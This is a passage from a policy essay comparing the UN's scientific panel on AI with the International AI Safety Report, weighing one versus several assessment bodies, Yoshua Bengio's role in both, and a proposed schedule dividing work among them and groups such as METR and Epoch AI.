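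| A scope that covers benefits as well as risks | Included, except for military uses |
| An open call, with states approving the final list of experts | Included |
| A council of states that approves the report | Left out |
| Four named working groups reporting every six months | Left out, though the panel may form groups |
| A ban on experts with ties to industry or government | Replaced by disclosure of interests |
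| Advisory councils for industry and civil society | Left out |
| A formal link to the AI Safety Report | Left out |

The UN therefore chose roughly what Pouget and colleagues had advised against. Pouget and colleagues feared that a report led only by scientists, under the UN's name, might say too little about risk and still lack the authority that comes from involving governments. The fear about risk has not come true, since Tucker and colleagues complained of too much emphasis on catastrophic risk. But the report may still lack authority, because governments have not had to take a position on the findings.

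The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation offers a partial remedy. Governments supply it with data and review its drafts but do not approve its reports. The General Assembly then passes a resolution acknowledging the reports, which adds to their standing without changing their text. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee. But a similar acknowledgement would be easy to add for a panel that already reports every year.

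### The case for one body

One body would give governments a single reference point. At the launch in July, recorded in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa hoped the report would bring member states "together to the same reality". With two reports, a government can cite whichever suits it. Bommasani says in a footnote that parallel work is usually harmless in research but can hinder consensus, because the aim is one collective view. Even differences of method can confuse readers. Bengio's team, for example, described AI's abilities by two standards of success within four months.

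Two bodies also compete for the same people. Five of the panel's 40 members contributed to the first full AI Safety Report: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Few people know the evidence well and can spare months of unpaid work, so each additional report makes it harder to staff the others.

Poorer countries have another reason to prefer a single UN body. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has members from countries such as Burkina Faso, Uganda and Saint Kitts and Nevis, whereas only about 30 mostly wealthy governments could nominate advisers to the AI Safety Report. A small ministry may have time to study only one report a year, and would reasonably choose the one its region helped write. The panel also promises to make its assessments available to all member states at the same time, though this is a smaller advantage because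 anyone can read the AI Safety Report too.

### The case for several

A report that 40 people must agree on will tend to omit findings that some of them dispute. Ressa described the preliminary report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. This process makes the remaining findings more convincing. But governments also need to hear about serious possibilities that only some experts accept, and a separate team with one chair can describe those without everyone's consent.

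Having several bodies also makes it less likely that losing one sponsor would end international assessment of AI. UK ministers could stop supporting the AI Safety Report, and the General Assembly can decide in 2027 whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

A second body could also reach a government that distrusts the first. The Inquirer reports that the US objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN chose its experts, and said it would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Neither objection applies easily to a report that the UK sponsors. Yet the US declined to back that report too, so this advantage has had little effect so far.

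An outside report can be influential without the UN's endorsement. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the UK government commissioned and published in 2006. UN bodies used it widely without any formal arrangement because it was good and relevant to their work.

Two bodies can also catch each other's mistakes, but only if different people make the judgements.

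### One scientist leading both reports

Neither body appears to have published an agreement on how they divide the work. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 AI Safety Report partly to complement the UN panel. In its FAQ, the UN panel calls its role "distinct and complementary" and contrasts itself with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", but the FAQ does not name the AI Safety Report. That report is already in its second edition, so the contrast is somewhat unfair to it.

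Some people have links to both the panel and the AI Safety Report. In February 2026, shortly before the panel elected him co-chair, Bengio told a session on the report that he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting", according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, sat on the report's first advisory panel, according to Counter Terror Business' *International AI expert panel unveiled*.

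Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing some experts and staff, because people who work on both reports can pass on findings and avoid needless overlap. Bengio presumably does this better than any written agreement could. But a shared leader has more influence over both reports than shared experts or staff would. Bengio has the final say on the wording of the AI Safety Report and is the most prominent AI scientist behind the UN report. Ressa and the other 38 members limit his influence at the UN, but nobody can do so to the same degree on the AI Safety Report.

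However good Bengio's judgement is, readers who suspect that both reports reflect one person's view of AI have no good way to check. The simplest solution would be for someone else to chair the AI Safety Report while Bengio co-chairs the panel. The report would lose some prestige, and perhaps some access to companies and ministers. If the UK wants to keep Bengio, it could appoint a second editor with no UN role, who would have the final say wherever the two reports cover the same question.

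The bodies should also write down who covers what. Pouget and colleagues suggest a memorandum in which the UN formally requests the independent report each year and explains how it will use it. They warn against closer ties, because a UN dispute could then delay the independent report, or officials could press its writers to make their findings match the UN's. Morse and colleagues proposed a closer tie, with the UK AI Security Institute as vice-chair of the UN's working group on risk. That would have made it easy to merge the reports and lose the second opinion.

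### Other assessments, from five-yearly to continuous

Governments can also draw on regular assessments that no government runs. The least frequent is AI100, a Stanford University study that its founders intend to last a century. An expert panel writes a report about every five years. The second edition appeared in September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT, and the third in November 2026, so for four years the latest edition described AI as it was before chatbots became widely popular. Such a report can still be useful on questions that change slowly, like what people expect of AI, but it is not a reliable guide to what current models can do.

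The AI Index began as an offshoot of AI100 and has come out almost every year since 2017. Its team at Stanford collects figures on research, test scores, investment, laws and public opinion. The team mostly leaves readers to decide what the figures mean for policy, which makes a broad yearly report much easier to produce. The AI bodies could reuse these figures and spend their own time judging the evidence.

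Some research groups publish data throughout the year. METR adds new models to its time-horizon chart, and Epoch AI keeps public databases of models, computing power and test scores. These updates are the quickest way to learn that something has changed. But each group decides for itself what to measure, and policymakers still need someone to explain whether a change matters.

### Who could do what, and who would correct whom

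| Speed | Who could do it | Subjects | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | METR, Epoch AI and similar groups | Capabilities, computing power | The AI Safety Report's writers, once a year |
| Within weeks | The UN AI Panel for incidents, the AI Safety Report's team for new models | One event or development at a time | Outside reviewers first, then the next annual report |
| Every year | The AI Safety Report | Capabilities, frontier risks, safeguards | Members of the UN AI Panel who did not work on it |
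| Every three years | The UN AI Panel | Work, rights, education, access, institutions | Governments and outside experts, in published comments |

The UN panel could move to this schedule without a new resolution, because the General Assembly requires an annual "summary report" but does not specify its length. After the comprehensive report planned for 2027, the panel could publish short updates for two years and its next full assessment in 2030. Both full assessments would fall in the second year of a panel's three-year term, when members have some experience and still have time to deal with criticism. The panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, so it would probably welcome the extra time.

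The drawback is that governments with little expertise of their own would depend on the AI Safety Report for the fastest-moving subjects while having little say in it. More of these governments should therefore be able to nominate its advisers and reviewers. In each yearly update, the UN panel could also include a page on where it disagrees with the latest AI Safety Report.

When the two bodies disagree, each should have a month to reply in public. They should explain whether they used different data, defined a term differently or judged the same evidence differently. The first two causes are usually easy to fix. If they judged the evidence differently, both views should stay published, because forcing them to agree would remove the main benefit of having two bodies.

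Companies should not have to answer separate requests from every assessor. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect confidential information from companies, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. AI safety institutes could do this for both bodies. If an intermediary removed too much, both reports would be misleading, so a few reviewers from each body should be able to inspect the original material.

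Neither body is responsible for setting out policy options. At the February session, Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, said a step was missing between the evidence and new laws. Scientists could list possible measures and their likely effects without choosing among them. Bengio wanted to add this to the AI Safety Report. The OECD, which already advises governments on AI policy, might be better placed to do it. A government can read even a neutral list as advice if its preferred measure is missing, and Bengio himself warned in July that if the UN panel made recommendations, its work would become "very politicized".
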